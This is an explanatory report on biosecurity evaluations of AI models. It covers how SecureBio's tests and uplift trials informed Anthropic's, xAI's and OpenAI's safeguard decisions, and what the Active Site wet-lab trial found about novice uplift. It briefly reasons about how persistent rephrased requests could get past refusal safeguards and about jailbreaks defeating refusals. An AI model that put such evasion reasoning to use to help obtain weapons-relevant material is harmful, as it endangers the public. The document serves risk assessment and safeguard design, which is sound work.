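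The long virology tasks separated the two models better, since Sonnet 4 scored only 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4's results raised its level of concern, and it cited stronger performance on "virus acquisition tasks" to explain why it treated the two models differently. This is the clearest case of a company basing a decision partly on a result from a test that SecureBio helped build. But Anthropic did not decide by the thresholds alone. One of Opus 4's scores was above the 80% threshold, yet the company did not conclude that the model had definitely reached ASL-3. Both of Sonnet 4's scores were in the range where further evaluation was required, and Anthropic decided from the rest of its evidence that ASL-2 was enough.

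Anthropic tied the decision most directly to an uplift trial that Deloitte graded. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored an average of 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times higher. The ratio for Sonnet 4 was 1.7. Anthropic had decided beforehand that the risk would be acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8 and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

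Opus 4 was therefore below the threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out ASL-3. The small size of the groups supports that judgement. Both averages had a margin of 13 points, and if the true average without Claude were 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would be about 2.9, which is above the threshold. On the other hand, every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, and a written plan is a weak substitute for laboratory work.

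Anthropic can remove the safeguards if later testing shows that Opus 4 does not need them. For now, automated classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. More than 100 security controls protect the model from theft, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions. It also saw acting early as a chance to test and improve the safeguards before they were clearly necessary.

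### SecureBio's material in rules and safeguards

xAI has used SecureBio's work both to set a threshold and to measure a safeguard. Its draft safety framework of February 2025 gave 15% on the VCT as an example threshold. This was a low bar, well below the experts' average. The framework that xAI adopted in August set a limit on what the model answers instead. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on a benchmark that xAI had made with SecureBio. xAI also gave Grok 4 filters that block certain topics.

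The new rule is more useful for current models because nearly all of them would exceed a 15% threshold on the VCT, whereas a company can still pass or fail a test of its safeguards. A model that refused only 66% of restricted queries, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on BioTIER, would fail xAI's test by a wide margin if the prompts were comparable. But a limit of 1 in 20 is not especially strict for a persistent user. If each rephrased request had an independent 5% chance of success, the user would have a better-than-even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can ban the user in the meantime, so companies also need to monitor accounts.

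SecureBio's specialists were also among the outside reviewers who helped refine the threat model for ChatGPT agent, which describes who might misuse it and at which steps they would need help. OpenAI used the threat model to sort biological content into categories, then used those categories to train refusals and build its monitors. SecureBio therefore contributed to the design of the safeguards as well as to the evidence for the High classification, although OpenAI does not say which parts came from SecureBio.

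SecureBio gave several developers lists of dangerous topics, which work at an earlier stage by keeping material out of the training data. BioTIER grew out of the same aim of restricting only the most dangerous knowledge. Marshall et al. (2026) designed its three tiers so that developers can treat each one differently. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains that the restrictions are selective because the vast majority of people who use AI for biology have legitimate purposes.

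Filtering the training data has an advantage over refusals because a jailbreak cannot extract what a model never learned. Filtering is less effective when the model can search the web, and ChatGPT agent was good at finding obscure publications. Filtering also makes SecureBio's influence hard to trace, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer removed a topic or the model learned it badly.

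SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro began to refuse many more of the hazardous BioTIER prompts after its release, which shows that Google changed the safeguards. Google may have been acting on one of SecureBio's results without announcing it, but the measurements cannot show why it made the change.

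## Whether high scores mean that people can do more in a laboratory

Companies had tightened their safeguards mostly because of results from written tests. In June 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed eight companies' biological testing to assess how strong that evidence was. As far as Epoch could tell, four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

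Epoch considered the VCT much more informative than the other two public tests in common use, LAB-Bench and WMDP. LAB-Bench includes questions in which models must find errors that its developers planted in published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. WMDP mostly resembles a science quiz.

Companies described most of their remaining tests so briefly that Epoch could not tell what they measured. One example is Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, which set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the internet group's average score. That group averaged 25%, so reaching the threshold would have required an average of 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. Scores may have been able to exceed 100%, or Anthropic may have expected the internet group to average 20% or less when it set the threshold. The system card does not give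 the range of possible scores, although publishing it would hardly help an attacker.

Epoch also found that the companies had barely tested the two things sceptics doubt most, which are physical skill learned by doing and access to a well-equipped laboratory. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. Epoch wrote that researchers would probably have to put people in a laboratory to learn much more. Active Site began doing so thirteen days later.

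### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI. Participants then worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours each. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions or guidance. The AI group could use all the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

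The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. (The trial used a harmless one.) Four people in the AI group did so, and five in the internet group. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. The table adds the success rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

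| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |

Cell culture showed the clearest benefit. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the control group, and this difference was significant. But that comparison excludes people who dropped out, so it loses some of random assignment's protection against bias.

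There were only nine completions in total, so the main result is weak evidence about modest effects. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

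The trial does rule out an effect as large as many people feared. If 27% of novices using AI could complete all three tasks, as the median forecaster expected, a result of four out of 77 would have been almost impossible. The highest true rate reasonably consistent with four successes is about 13%.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for the core sequence was 1.32. This analysis deserves less weight because they added it after low completion rates had weakened the planned ones. It suggests that AI probably helped a little and probably did not triple the chance of success.

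The AI group also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group got that far. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be. Anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so the comparisons largely count the same people again.

The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the core tasks as separate exercises. Five people in the internet group completed those tasks, but this doesn't mean that one novice in fifteen could make a virus independently from scratch.

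### Much better answers on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a large effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in the same month as Hong and colleagues' results. The team came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that provides data and tests to AI developers. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, novices with AI were right about 17% of the time and those with only the internet about 5%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4.

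On the VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for expert virologists. The novices with AI also outscored the experts on SecureBio's test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%), but scored lower than them on molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%). Overall, they outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

These comparisons need some care because only ten people took the written tests, and some participants in the study had experience evaluating models or writing prompts. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time. But time alone is unlikely to explain why novices with AI outscored the experts, since novices without AI did so badly.

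The benefit disappeared on a long virology task, where novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that AI would otherwise have helped novices find it. Refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected this task, so it is weak evidence either way.

Both studies can be right because they measured different things. The VCT measures whether answers are correct. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer and then carry out the advice by hand. In the laboratory study, participants who failed any one of the three core tasks also failed the main measure.

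The VCT probably also exaggerates the advantage of AI over the internet, because it contains only questions that non-experts could not answer by searching the web. The novices scored 5.1%, not far above guessing. The laboratory tasks were not selected this way, and both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even a perfect assistant could not have doubled the success rate there.

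Bad advice also explains some of the gap. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report how SecureBio and RAND re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the cloning task, which begins with choices that a person can make entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 60 people requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

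But many of the 56 had requested several options, including wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 people used the wrong materials in their final attempt and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

As a rough estimate, if better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly were probably more capable than those who did not. Participants would also still have had to produce the virus, which only 18% of the AI group managed.

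### What forecasters made of the results

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to estimate the danger from both kinds of evidence. In its first survey, 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 forecasters with strong track records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on the VCT.

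Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then compared o3 with five teams of virologists and found that it had already matched the best team by April 2025. Matching that team is more impressive than o3's lead over individual virologists.

The forecasts are not entirely consistent. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, slightly lower than their figure for a high test score, even though the ability to make a virus is much closer to the danger than any test score is. They may have taken a high VCT score as a sign that AI would help skilled people too, or they may have been unable to distinguish between such small probabilities. Either way, the fivefold increase is better treated as a sign of considerably greater worry than as a measurement. The experts also thought the 1.25% risk would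 fall to 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaks and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

The institute later ran a separate survey asking 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for predictions about the Active Site trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes their predictions.

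| Group | Predicted success with AI | Predicted success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 16% | 8% |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, although the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. Virologists may forget how hard the work was to learn because they do it every day. Specialists underestimated how well AI would do on the written test and overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory.

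Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change seems about right, because the trial ruled out a large effect but not a modest one.

The starting figure of 0.3% is more surprising, because by then o3 had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The second survey had different participants and a slightly wider definition of an outbreak, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, people seem to give a hypothetical test score more weight than a real one.

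Respondents' median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They did not expect such a result soon, and predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### Newer models, better users and experts

The Active Site trial's results may not hold for current models, because the AI group mostly used older ones such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, and got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Since then the best VCT score has risen from about 44% to about 61%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly written prompts better. Both changes should help novices in particular and make the forecast of 7% for 2026 look low. But Rodriguez and colleagues tested the models' advice without having new novices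 follow it in a laboratory.

Written tests can't settle this either, though some are becoming more realistic. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter most for real-world risk. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI reasoned that tests built on figures chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. The new test comes closer to measuring the help a novice would need, but no novices take part in it.

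Another objection is that the participants used AI badly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph is often the easiest way to show a model what has gone wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, scoring 49.2% on molecular biology against the novices' 25.3%. A determined attacker might learn to use AI better with practice, but participants in the Active Site trial who used it more or uploaded more images did no better at cell culture.

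The trial's conditions were also unrealistic, in ways that both understate and overstate what real attackers could do. Participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, limits that real attackers would not face. But participants were given a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

Some of the disagreement is about how hard laboratory skills are to learn. SecureBio's *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that critics use "tacit knowledge" to cover both basic techniques, which take days or weeks to learn, and diagnosing unfamiliar failures, which takes years of experience. On this view, the simplest biological misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The cell culture result supports this argument, since most novices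 succeeded even without AI at a task experts had expected to be hard. But only 7% of the internet group completed all three core tasks, which suggests that a series of learnable skills can still be a serious barrier, at least over eight weeks.

The trial also leaves out people who already have those skills. Novices get so much attention partly because there are so many of them. Suppose they outnumber trained biologists a thousand to one, and the same small share of each group wants to cause mass harm. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, a biologist would have to be a thousand times as likely to succeed as a novice, which is quite possible if a novice's chance is close to zero.

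A model could also become useful to experts well before a trial with novices showed any effect, because experts ask more precise questions, recognise wrong answers and can act on right ones. Past attacks give some support to this concern. The FBI concluded that a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, also had trained scientists, although its attempts at biological attacks failed.

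There is some evidence that models can improve skilled work. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard laboratory method over several rounds of experiments and made it 79 times more efficient. The work was harmless, and the figure measures improvement in the method rather than uplift.

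### The cost of better evidence

A post by one of the trial's senior authors at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. The author estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million, and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another well-known written test. On these figures, the trial cost nearly five times as much as the VCT but less than LAB-Bench. Researchers can use a written test to score each new model for little extra money, whereas a trial needs new participants each time, but written tests also stop being useful, often within months.

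According to the METR post, time and staff are harder to find than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. No company will hold back a model that long for a result. The author proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from product launches, to check whether companies are still interpreting the quicker written tests correctly. This would work only for models whose safeguards a company can still tighten after release, and only if the danger in the meantime is tolerable. Trials with experts would be harder still, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

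Two trials of the same size each year would cost up to $3.8 million, and they would need to be larger to settle the question. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, more than three times as many as Active Site had. Most of the costs are fixed, according to METR, and adding another AI model for the same participants to use is cheap, but finding several hundred people who can spend eight weeks in a laboratory is expensive.
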